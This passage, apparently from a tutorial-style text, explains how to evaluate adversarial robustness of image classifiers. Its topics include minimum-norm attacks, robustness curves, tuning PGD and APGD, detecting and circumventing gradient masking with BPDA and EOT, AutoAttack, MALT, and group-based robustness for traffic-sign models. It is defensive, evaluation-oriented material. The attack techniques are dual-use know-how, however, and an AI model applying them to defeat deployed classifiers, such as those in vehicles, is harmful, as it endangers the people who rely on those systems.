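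Suppose the margin is 1 − x₁ − x₂² and the input is (0, 0). The gradient there is (−1, 0), so an attack that follows it changes only x₁ and reaches the boundary at (1, 0), an ℓ2 distance of 1. The x₂ component of the gradient is also zero at that point, so the gradient doesn't direct the attack toward a closer boundary point. But the point (0.5, 0.71) lies on the same boundary, at a distance of 0.87.

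Such gaps can be large. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.11 on the MNIST network where Carlini and Wagner measured an average distance of 1.36. Pintor and colleagues ran three attacks on a robust MNIST model, tuning each one separately for every image. The median ℓ1 distance was 109.4 with FAB, 5.44 with an attack that starts from an image of another class, and 1.96 with FMN. All three are valid upper bounds, but a tester who ran only FAB would have overestimated the median distance by a factor of at least 55.

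On small enough networks, an exact solver can measure how much larger an attack's perturbation is than the smallest one that causes an error. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) started from perturbations found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used the solver Reluplex to search for the smallest possible ones. It covered ten images and nine wrong labels for each combination of network and norm. Some searches ran out of time, so the true minimum distance was sometimes unknown even for these small networks.

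For larger networks, testers can run several attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image. This distance is still an upper bound, but it is at least as tight as the bound from any one of those attacks.

### The robustness curve

A minimum-norm attack gives a distance d(x) for each test input. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε:

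R(ε) = (number of test inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of test inputs)

The robustness curve plots R(ε) against ε. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, because inputs the model already misclassifies have a distance of zero. It never rises as ε grows.

One run of the attack provides the whole curve. Suppose a tester measures these ℓ∞ distances, in steps of 1/255, for two invented models on the same ten images:

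- Model P: 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 14, 20
- Model Q: 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 7, 8, 17, 18, 22

Counting the distances above each budget gives the curves:

| Budget ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Model Q | 70% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

The tester can read off the result for any other budget from the same lists, without attacking the models again. PGD would need a new run for each budget. When Croce and Hein tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at five budgets, PGD took 31,900 seconds, or about 6,380 per budget. FAB took 12,093 seconds for all five, with the same number of random starts. PGD would have been faster for a single budget. It could also have saved time by skipping images for which it had already caused an error at a smaller budget.

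The curves of P and Q cross, with P more robust at 8/255 and Q more robust at 16/255. The curves of real models cross too. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 robust CIFAR-10 models at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. A ranking at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

The area under the curve combines all budgets into one number, which equals the average distance. It is 6.9/255 for P and 7.7/255 for Q, so Q scores higher even though P is more robust at 8/255. The area does not show where a model is strong, so a tester who cares about small perturbations should look at that part of the curve.

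Because each distance is an upper bound, the measured curve lies on or above the true one, and further searching can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation when comparing a new model with an established one. In one case, the new model's curve after 4,000 queries per image lay below the established model's curve after 12,000. Another 8,000 queries per image on the new model could not have reversed that result. A stronger attack might still lower the established model's curve, so the reliability of the comparison depends on the attack used to measure that curve.

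## Tuning the attack so that a failed search is not mistaken for robustness

An attack can miss errors, so high robust accuracy can come from a strong model or from a weak attack. Many published figures come from weak attacks. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 models from papers that had proposed defences, using AutoAttack, a set of four attacks they designed as a minimum standard. For 48 of the models, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. One MNIST model fell from 64.25% to 0%. Most of the original papers had used PGD or a weaker attack.

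### Step size and number of steps

PGD moves each input entry by a fixed amount α at each step. With a budget of 8 colour levels, an entry may have to travel 16 levels, from one edge of its allowed range to the other. If α is half a level and the attack runs for 20 steps, no entry can travel more than 10 levels. An α of 16 levels is too large, because every step sends each entry to an edge of its range and the attack never reaches the values in between.

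Extra steps help only up to a point. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with seven different step sizes. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which did not give better final results. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. Too few steps are also a problem. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) points to two defences whose developers had tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD, and which later proved less robust than reported.

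Auto-PGD, or APGD, is Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and stops at set checkpoints to decide whether to halve them. It does so in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- Neither the step size nor the highest loss found so far has changed since the last checkpoint.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best point it has found. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the early, long steps.

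In a run of 100 steps, the attack decides whether to halve its step size at checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8 levels, the initial step size is 16 levels. It stays at 16 after the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint, it finishes with a step size of a sixteenth of a level. The long early steps let the attack explore the whole budget before shorter steps refine the best point it has found.

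On 43 models, with cross-entropy loss, APGD lowered average robust accuracy to 54.00%, and the best fixed-step version of PGD lowered it to 54.84%. A well-chosen fixed step is thus nearly as good on average, and the main benefit of APGD is that the tester does not have to search for a good step size.

### Starting points

PGD's result can depend on where it starts. In the three-class example of the previous section, PGD with very small steps reached the error from about 28% of random starting points. Five independent starts would have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.72⁵) of finding it, and ten would have about a 96% chance.

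Restarts use up queries, though. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each attack 2,000 queries per image. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% on the paper's measure of attack strength (explained later in this section). The version in ART, a widely used software library, scored 26%. ART's default was five random starts instead of one, so the attack ran out of queries before it had tried small perturbation budgets.

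A random start can also use up the perturbation budget in an ℓ0 attack, because it changes many entries before the search begins and each changed entry counts against the budget. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, found that random starts were mostly unsuitable for ℓ0 attacks.

### The loss

Margin loss avoids the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores, so extreme rescaling could in principle disable it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference between scores. They call the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

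DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the cat picture with scores of 4.1, 3.3 and 0.6, DLR is −0.8/3.5, or about −0.23. Multiplying all the scores by 10 gives −8/35, which is the same number.

With APGD, average robust accuracy on the 43 models was 54.00% under cross-entropy, 49.46% under margin loss and 48.53% under DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by more than 5 points, while replacing the best fixed-step PGD with APGD lowered it by less than 2 under each loss.

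Sheatsley and colleagues found the opposite order on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, where attacks with cross-entropy beat the matching attacks with DLR in 96% of comparisons. They suggest that an attack works well when it uses the loss the model was trained on. Both results can be right, because Croce and Hein's collection includes several models with masked gradients, on which cross-entropy fails badly and raises the average. Testers who do not know which kind of model they have should run the attack with both losses.

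### The norm and the software

A tester has to apply an attack's limits during the search, because clipping the finished perturbation can ruin it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) further limited ℓ1 attacks by capping the change to any single entry. Applying the cap at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping at the end. Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation when the search can no longer compensate by changing other entries.

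The experiments also exposed errors that the uncapped attack had missed. Every perturbation allowed with a cap is also allowed without one, so a cap cannot create new errors. On one ImageNet model, APGD had a success rate of 63.50% without a cap and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255, so the uncapped attack must have missed an error in at least 3.75% of the images.

Two implementations of the same attack may differ in strength. In Cinà and colleagues' ImageNet tests under ℓ∞, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib's version used DLR. Pintor and colleagues found a more obvious fault in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries. The code returned the last point of the search even when that point did not fool the model and an earlier one had.

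### Gradient masking

All of these settings depend on a useful gradient, so improving them may not help when a model masks its gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence itself spoils the gradient. The paper describes three ways this happens and a remedy for each.

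**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every colour level to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a level usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, even though a change of a few levels may move the value to the next multiple. An attack can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding in the forward pass but computes the gradient in the backward pass as if the rounding had returned its input unchanged.

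**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness, for instance by resizing each image at random. A single gradient reflects only one random draw, so expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws. Croce and Hein use 20 draws per step when they attack such defences.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by writing the input as a function of other variables and searching over those. They choose the function so that the loop leaves the input unchanged.

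With these methods they completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other, within the budgets that the defences' developers had set. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and they kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that point to masked gradients. Each contradicts something that should hold for any working attack.

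- **A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.** The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.** The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more.
- **Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses.** They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on fewer than 100% of inputs.** Without a limit, the attack could turn the picture into one of another class.
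- **A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.**

Any of these signs is good evidence that the search has failed, but their absence is only weak evidence that it succeeded. Researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. A yes-or-no test also doesn't show how serious the masking is. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes several measures of it that take little computation.

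A plot of the loss around an input can show why an attack fails. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss for a defence with random pre-processing. The surface was full of spikes where gradient descent could get stuck. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, so the randomness had caused most of the spikes. One large dip remained, so averaging over the randomness would not have been enough to fix the attack.

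### AutoAttack

Because different attacks fail on different models, AutoAttack runs four of them with fixed settings:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, for 100 steps each.
3. FAB, the minimum-norm attack described in the previous section, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

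An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table shows Croce and Hein's results, in per cent, for four CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Three use defences proposed in 2020 by Pang et al., Xiao et al. and Chan et al. The fourth is the adversarially trained network of Mądry et al.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
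|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

A tester who ran only APGD with cross-entropy would have judged Pang's model almost immune, but it has no robustness at this budget. FAB found no errors in Xiao's model. Square Attack was the most successful attack on that model, which is one of the warning signs above, and the combined figure is lower than Square Attack's alone because the attacks succeeded on different images. The three gradient attacks give similar results only on Mądry's model.

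Across all 49 models, targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best one. Cross-entropy trailed the best attack by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

AutoAttack's settings are the same for every model, so a defence may happen to resist all four of its attacks without being robust. RobustBench ranks models by AutoAttack but also records the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated, and it flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

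Its CIFAR-100 ranking listed 38 models in April 2026. The leader had a robust accuracy of 42.67% under AutoAttack, which MALT, a later targeted attack, had lowered to 42.66%. The second-ranked model adds a component called MeanSparse to the leader's network. MeanSparse replaces values close to a feature's average with the average itself, which blocks the gradient much as rounding does. Under AutoAttack, this model had a robust accuracy of 44.78%, about 2 points above the original network. APGD with BPDA lowered it to 42.25%, slightly below the original, so the whole apparent gain came from AutoAttack's failure to work around MeanSparse.

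For 34 of the 38 models, AutoAttack still gives the lowest known figure. Better attacks may have failed to lower that figure for some of these models and may never have been tried on others.

### Automated search over attack settings

Adapting an attack by hand takes expertise, and even experts can miss effective adaptations. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, all published with their developers' own adapted attacks. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) treated choosing among the usual adaptations as a search problem. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, works in two stages.

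The method first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It applies BPDA wherever possible, then tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size, using APGD with cross-entropy as the trial attack. It uses the altered network only to calculate perturbations, and counts a perturbation as a success only if it also fools the original model.

The second stage chooses the attack, its loss and its settings. There are too many combinations to try on every image, so the tool tests a set of candidates on a small sample, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats until one candidate is left. It then searches for a second attack using only the images on which the first one failed, and chooses later attacks the same way.

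On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it was about as strong or slightly stronger. The tool can combine only the techniques in its library, so a defence that only a new kind of attack can break would still look robust.

Sheatsley and colleagues also built attacks from interchangeable parts, to test whether any single attack is best. They combined four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms and four optimisers, and independently switched random starts and Carlini and Wagner's change of variable on or off. This gave 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known. They ran the attacks on seven datasets, including images, network traffic and malware.

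No attack was the strongest at every budget. On MNIST, the best new ℓ2 attack brought accuracy below 1% with half the perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed. Under ℓ∞, the best new attack needed only 8% less perturbation than the best previously known attack.

The ranking of attacks also changed between settings. For ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, the ten best attacks against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. An attack tuned on an undefended model may therefore be a poor choice for a defended one. Some components did have a consistent effect. The change of variable hurt in all 86 statistically significant comparisons that involved it, while random starts helped in 51 of 83.

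### Attack frontiers

If no attack is always best, a tester needs to know how far a given attack falls short. The true smallest perturbations are unknown, so AttackBench runs many attacks on the same images and uses the smallest distance found for each image instead. Scionis and colleagues call the robustness curve drawn from these distances the attack frontier.

Suppose two attacks produce these ℓ∞ distances, in steps of 1/255, on ten images, two of which the model already misclassifies:

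| | Distances | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0, 0, 2, 4, 7, 6, 12, 10, 17, 20 | 7.8 |
| Attack 2 | 0, 0, 5, 3, 5, 9, 9, 15, 14, 20 | 8.0 |
| Frontier | 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 14, 20 | 6.9 |

The averages equal the areas under the three curves. The optimality index compares them with an attack that finds nothing. Its curve would stay at the model's ordinary accuracy, 80%, all the way to 20/255, where the frontier reaches zero. The area under that flat line is 0.8 × 20 = 16. The index is the area an attack removes from this, divided by the area the frontier removes:

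index = (16 − attack's area) / (16 − frontier's area)

The ratio is 8.2/9.1, or 90%, for Attack 1 and 8.0/9.1, or 88%, for Attack 2. Together they reach 100%, because each finds a smaller perturbation than the other on some images.

None of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested averaged 100% on their index. The top attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 98.4% under ℓ0, 93.2% under ℓ1, 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.6% under ℓ∞. None of these top attacks used a fixed step size. The index depends on the collection of attacks, so a perturbation that they all missed does not lower any attack's score.

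Scionis and colleagues use the index to build combinations of attacks that fit within a limited number of queries. They started from seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a minimum-norm version of APGD. Each attack had a basic run and could also have nine targeted runs, and most could have five random restarts. Running everything would take a lot of computation, since one attack in all 15 versions takes up to 15,000 queries per image.

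They divide the queries with a greedy procedure:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to each higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000. Calculate how much the average index would rise per extra query.
3. Make the change with the largest rise per query.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or no change helps.

For ℓ0 and 4,000 queries, for example, the procedure assigned 3,200 queries to an attack called σ-zero and its restarts, 600 to a second attack and 200 to FMN. Continuing the procedure produced the larger sets for 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

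The researchers chose the sets on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The average index on the new models was within 0.4 points of the average on the first 17, so the sets were not merely fitted to the models used to choose them. The next table compares the 12,000-query sets with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models.

| Norm | Index at least as high as AutoAttack's | Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε at least as low | Average difference in robust accuracy |
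|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Each comparison favours a different method, because the sets were built to maximise the index over the whole curve, while AutoAttack searches at one budget. The new sets do best under ℓ2, where with only 4,000 queries they matched or beat AutoAttack at its usual budget on all 13 models. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query set. Under ℓ∞, the norm most researchers use, AutoAttack is slightly better at its usual budget.

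AutoAttack also often used fewer than 12,000 queries because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. It used between 192 and 7,006 per image, depending on the model and norm. However, it provides only one point on the curve. All seven attacks in the new sets need gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the method does not properly test models with masked gradients.

AutoAttack's rankings also change with ε. All ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞, in addition to the ℓ2 shifts described in the previous section.

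Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing a budget. They build a defence frontier from the largest distance that any model achieved on each image, then score each model by dividing the area under its curve by the area under the frontier. The ranking depends heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ was 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

### Attacks that need no gradients

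Black-box attacks give an independent check for masked gradients, and they are the only option when a tester cannot access the model's parameters.

Square Attack needs the model's scores. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the image, sends the result to the model and keeps the change if the margin falls. It never calculates a gradient, so gradient masking does not affect it.

HopSkipJump needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. There it tries many small random changes, notes which ones keep the answer wrong, and averages them to estimate the direction that leads further into the misclassified region. It takes a step in that direction, moves towards the original again to reach the boundary at a closer point, and repeats.

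Each label carries little information, so these estimates take many queries. For an image with 3,072 entries and a boundary that is flat nearby, 100 random changes give a direction whose similarity to the true one is about 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With 1,000 changes, the similarity is about 0.41. A white-box attacker gets the exact direction from one forward and one backward pass.

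In a transfer attack, the tester calculates perturbations on a substitute model and tries them on the real one, as Biggio and colleagues did with their substitute detector of malicious PDF files.

| Attack | What the tester must see | Queries to the real model, per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, 100 steps | The whole model | 200 (100 forward, 100 backward) |
| Square Attack, as in AutoAttack | Scores | Up to 5,000 |
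| HopSkipJump | Labels | Hundreds or more for each step |
| Transfer | Labels | 1, plus those for training the substitute |

Transfer attacks need by far the fewest resources, but their failures are the hardest to interpret. If a perturbation fools the substitute but not the real model, the real model may be robust, or the attack may have failed only because the two models differ.

A tester who can see only a model's scores should expect to overestimate its robustness. In Croce and Hein's study, Square Attack alone gave a robust accuracy 7 to 10 points higher than the full AutoAttack set on the ten CIFAR-10 models that did best under AutoAttack at 8/255. Many of those models probably have useful gradients, which Square Attack cannot exploit. On MNIST, however, Square Attack was at least as strong as each of the other three attacks in AutoAttack on all nine models.

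### Checks on a finished test

Pintor and colleagues devised quantitative, automated checks for the common causes of a failed search. As with software tests, passing them rules out only the known faults. The researchers run the first two checks on a small random sample of inputs before the main attack, and the next three after it.

| Check | Sign of a fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the gradient of the loss for each input | It is exactly zero, or the calculation returns an error | BPDA |
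| Measure the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | It differs from the original loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over random draws |
| Test every point that the attack visited | An earlier point fooled the model and the last one did not | Return the best point |
| Look at the last 10 steps | They account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps, or larger ones |
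| Run the perturbed inputs through the complete system | They fool a simplified copy but not the real model | Include the missing parts in the attack |

The last row covers a common shortcut. One defence compressed images before classifying them, but its developers left out the compression when they calculated the attack, so the attack targeted a different model from the one they were defending.

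If these checks find nothing and the attack still fails, Pintor and colleagues remove the limit on the perturbation for a small sample of inputs. If the attack fails even then, the search is stuck where the loss is flat, and the tester has to try another loss. When a fault shows up only after the attack has run, the tester needs to fix it and repeat the attack only on the inputs the fault affected.

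## General and targeted tests

Robust accuracy counts every misclassification equally, however strong the attack that finds it, so a tester who cares more about some errors than others has to decide in advance which ones matter. For example, a car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign will probably still slow down, but one that mistakes it for an 80 km/h sign may not.

### What "general" and "targeted" mean

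In research, a "targeted" attack is meant to make a model predict one chosen wrong label. O'Reilly's *Robustness*, a book chapter for engineers, uses the word the same way. The meaning of "general" is less settled. Some practitioners use it for tests with noise or bad weather, and Carlini and colleagues ask developers of "general defenses" to test them against noise, rotations and common image faults.

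Here, a general test covers all classes and counts all wrong answers equally. A targeted test fixes in advance which classes to attack, which wrong answers count, or both. Tests with random noise or weather do not search for the worst case, so they fit neither definition.

Both general and targeted tests can use either targeted or untargeted attacks. AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as still a popular benchmark, produces a general score even though two of its four attacks are targeted. A tester who perturbs only stop signs and accepts any wrong answer is running a targeted test with an untargeted attack.

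### Three objectives

Each attack below searches the perturbations within the budget. As before, z is the model's scores on the altered input, and y is the correct class.

- **Untargeted:** maximise the margin loss, (highest wrong score − z_y).
- **Targeted at class t:** maximise (z_t − highest other score). When this is positive, the model's answer is t.
- **Multi-targeted:** maximise (z_t − z_y) for each wrong class t in turn, and accept any error that turns up.

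*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced the multi-targeted attack, which uses targets only to guide the search. Suppose a run on an image of a stop sign aims at "yield" and raises that score above "stop", but "no entry" rises higher still. This run succeeds as a multi-targeted attack, which only requires a wrong answer, but would fail as a targeted attack because the answer is not "yield".

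The targeted and untargeted problems are closely related. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that causes any error, and d_t(x) the size of the smallest one that makes the model answer t. Then

d(x) = min over t ≠ y of d_t(x)

Any perturbation that produces a wrong class t causes an error, so no d_t can be smaller than d. The smallest perturbation that causes an error must produce some wrong class, and for that class d_t equals d. In the earlier three-class example, that class was C, not the runner-up B.

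### Why targets can strengthen a general test

A perfect untargeted attack would gain nothing from targets, since it would already find the nearest wrong class. Real attacks can head for the wrong one. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has one input and three classes. To put invented numbers on their example, let the perturbation δ lie between −1 and 1, and let the two wrong classes have these scores relative to the correct class:

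class 1: δ − 1.2  class 2: −1.3δ − 1.2

At δ = 1, class 1 reaches −0.2, so the model is still right. At δ = −1, class 2 reaches 0.1 and the model errs. An attack using margin loss raises whichever wrong class is ahead, so it climbs towards class 1 and fails if it starts above zero, and succeeds only if it starts below zero, where it climbs towards class 2. With two random starts, at least one therefore succeeds 75% of the time. Running one attack aimed at each class takes the same computation and always succeeds.

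In a linear model, each difference z_t − z_y rises steadily in one direction, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a false peak. Margin loss is the largest of these differences and can have a peak at more than one edge of the budget. Gowal and colleagues prove that one run per wrong class always finds the worst perturbation in a linear model if the set of allowed inputs is convex, as it is under the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

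In another test, on a million random linear models with three classes, PGD with margin loss and two random starts found an error 96.16% of the time when one existed. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. Good classifiers tend to have few wrong classes within reach, so an untargeted attack is most likely to miss errors on the models that look best.

The benefit carries over to some neural networks. With equal numbers of gradient calculations, tuned PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.51%, and the multi-targeted attack reduced it to 44.05%. On a second robust CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. On a robust MNIST network, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for the multi-targeted attack. Gowal and colleagues found that this network behaves less linearly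 near its inputs and concluded that extra random starts matter more there than the choice of loss.

Even a modest difference between attacks can change how two networks compare. When two ImageNet networks from the same research group were tested with PGD, the one with added "denoising" layers looked more robust, but the two performed equally well under the multi-targeted attack.

A badly chosen target makes an attack much weaker. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) tested SimBA, a black-box attack that tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct class. SimBA succeeded on 43% of images against an undefended ImageNet network. Its success rate rose to 70% when it switched early in the search to raising the probability of the leading wrong class, but was 14% when the target was a random wrong class.

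The switch made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks. It did not help Square Attack with margin loss either, because that loss already tracks the leading wrong class.

### Choosing targets with MALT

A tester can aim at all nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999. AutoAttack picks nine of them by score, while MALT, the attack by Melamed and colleagues, picks nine by estimated distance:

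1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores.
2. For each one, divide the margin by the norm of the margin's gradient.
3. Run APGD with DLR loss towards the nine classes with the smallest ratios, and stop at the first error.

DeepFool makes the same estimate at every step, while MALT makes it only once, at the original image. Melamed and colleagues found that as an image is changed into an adversarial example, its class scores usually stay close to a straight-line prediction, which helps explain why one estimate at the start is enough.

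They compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine robust models, at the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

| Dataset | Models | Robust accuracy under MALT, compared with AutoAttack | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0 to 0.07 points lower | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.02 to 0.06 points lower | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

MALT found an error on every image where AutoAttack did, plus a few more. Ranking all 999 wrong classes instead of 100 gave the same robust accuracy, 59.84%, on the one ImageNet model where the researchers tried it.

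The fivefold speed-up matches the difference in computation. For an image that withstands every attack, MALT runs 1,900 forward and backward passes and AutoAttack runs 9,727. The speed-up is smaller on CIFAR-100 because more of its images fail early, and AutoAttack skips its remaining attacks on those images.

MALT is faster than AutoAttack only because it leaves out AutoAttack's other three attacks; ranking the targets adds 100 backward passes. The omitted attacks found nothing extra on these nine models. MALT is therefore a good fast test for models with useful gradients, but without Square Attack it is a poor replacement for AutoAttack when a tester suspects gradient masking.

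### A table of source and target classes

A better search makes a general score more accurate, but the score still does not show which errors produced it. To identify these errors, a tester can run a separate targeted attack for every pair of source and target classes.

The two tables below do this for two small traffic-sign models, using invented numbers. Each model has four classes and correctly classifies 100 unaltered images of each. A cell gives the number of source-class images that an attack caused the model to classify as the target class. The last column gives the number of images for which at least one of the three attacks succeeded.

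**Model A (invented numbers)**

| Source class | → Stop | → Yield | → 50 km/h | → 80 km/h | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 28 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Yield | 26 | – | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| 50 km/h | 3 | 4 | – | 38 | 40 |
| 80 km/h | 2 | 3 | 39 | – | 40 |

**Model B (invented numbers)**

| Source class | → Stop | → Yield | → 50 km/h | → 80 km/h | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 6 | 24 | 19 | 30 |
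| Yield | 8 | – | 20 | 17 | 30 |
| 50 km/h | 22 | 12 | – | 25 | 40 |
| 80 km/h | 18 | 14 | 27 | – | 40 |

The cells in a row can add up to more than the last column, because attacks may be able to turn one image into several classes.

Both models fail on 140 of the 400 images, so both have a robust accuracy of 65%. They also make the same number of errors in every source class, so splitting the score by true class would not distinguish them. But suppose that attacks can make Model A misread 3 stop signs as one of the two speed limits, and can make Model B misread 27 that way. These totals are consistent with the tables, and they make the dangerous error nine times as common in Model B.

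An untargeted attack would not fill in these tables reliably, because it records only one wrong answer per image. Given the totals above, three of Model B's stop signs can be misclassified as either a yield sign or a speed limit. An untargeted attack that happened to reach "yield" on all three would find only 24 of the 27 stop signs that can be misclassified as speed limits.

### Group-based robustness

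In the example, an attacker who wants a car to drive through a junction does not care which speed limit the car's model outputs, so the relevant measure covers a group of target classes. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) defines such a measure. The tester names a set S of source classes and, for each source class s, a set T_s of target classes. An attack on an input from s succeeds if the model outputs any class in T_s, and group-based robustness is the probability that the attack fails.

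For stop signs read as speed limits, it is 97% for Model A and 73% for Model B. An untargeted attack is the special case where T_s contains every wrong class, and a targeted attack is the case where T_s contains only one class.

The full definition also covers goals that require several errors at once. In one of the paper's examples, a bank vault opens only when a face-recognition system identifies three different members of staff, so burglars who can perfectly impersonate only one employee can't open it.

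The usual scores can overstate or understate the risk of a group attack. Untargeted robustness counts harmless errors, so it gives a risk of 30% for stop signs in both models. A common targeted score picks a random wrong class for each image. Its expected success rate for stop signs is the average of the three cells in that row, about 10% for Model A and 16% for Model B. This is higher than Model A's actual risk of 3%, because most of the successes are harmless "yield" answers, but lower than the 27% risk for Model B, where a real attacker can choose whichever speed limit works.

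Lin and colleagues tested the idea on real networks with a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Their attacker wanted to make cars brake suddenly. To do this, the attacker tried to change a speed-limit sign, or a sign ending a limit, into an order to stop or a limit of at most half the true one. A 20 km/h sign had three dangerous targets: "stop", "no entry" and "no vehicles". A 120 km/h sign had seven, those three plus the limits of 20, 30, 50 and 60 km/h.

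For each combination of network design and norm, they trained 100 copies that differed only in their random initial weights. In most cases, group-based robustness varied more between copies than the other measures did. Its correlation with ordinary accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness was weak, generally between −0.4 and 0.4. A developer choosing among these copies by their general scores would have learned little about the risk of sudden braking.

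However, the comparison is between near-identical models, whose general scores differ little. The correlation could well be stronger across models of very different quality.

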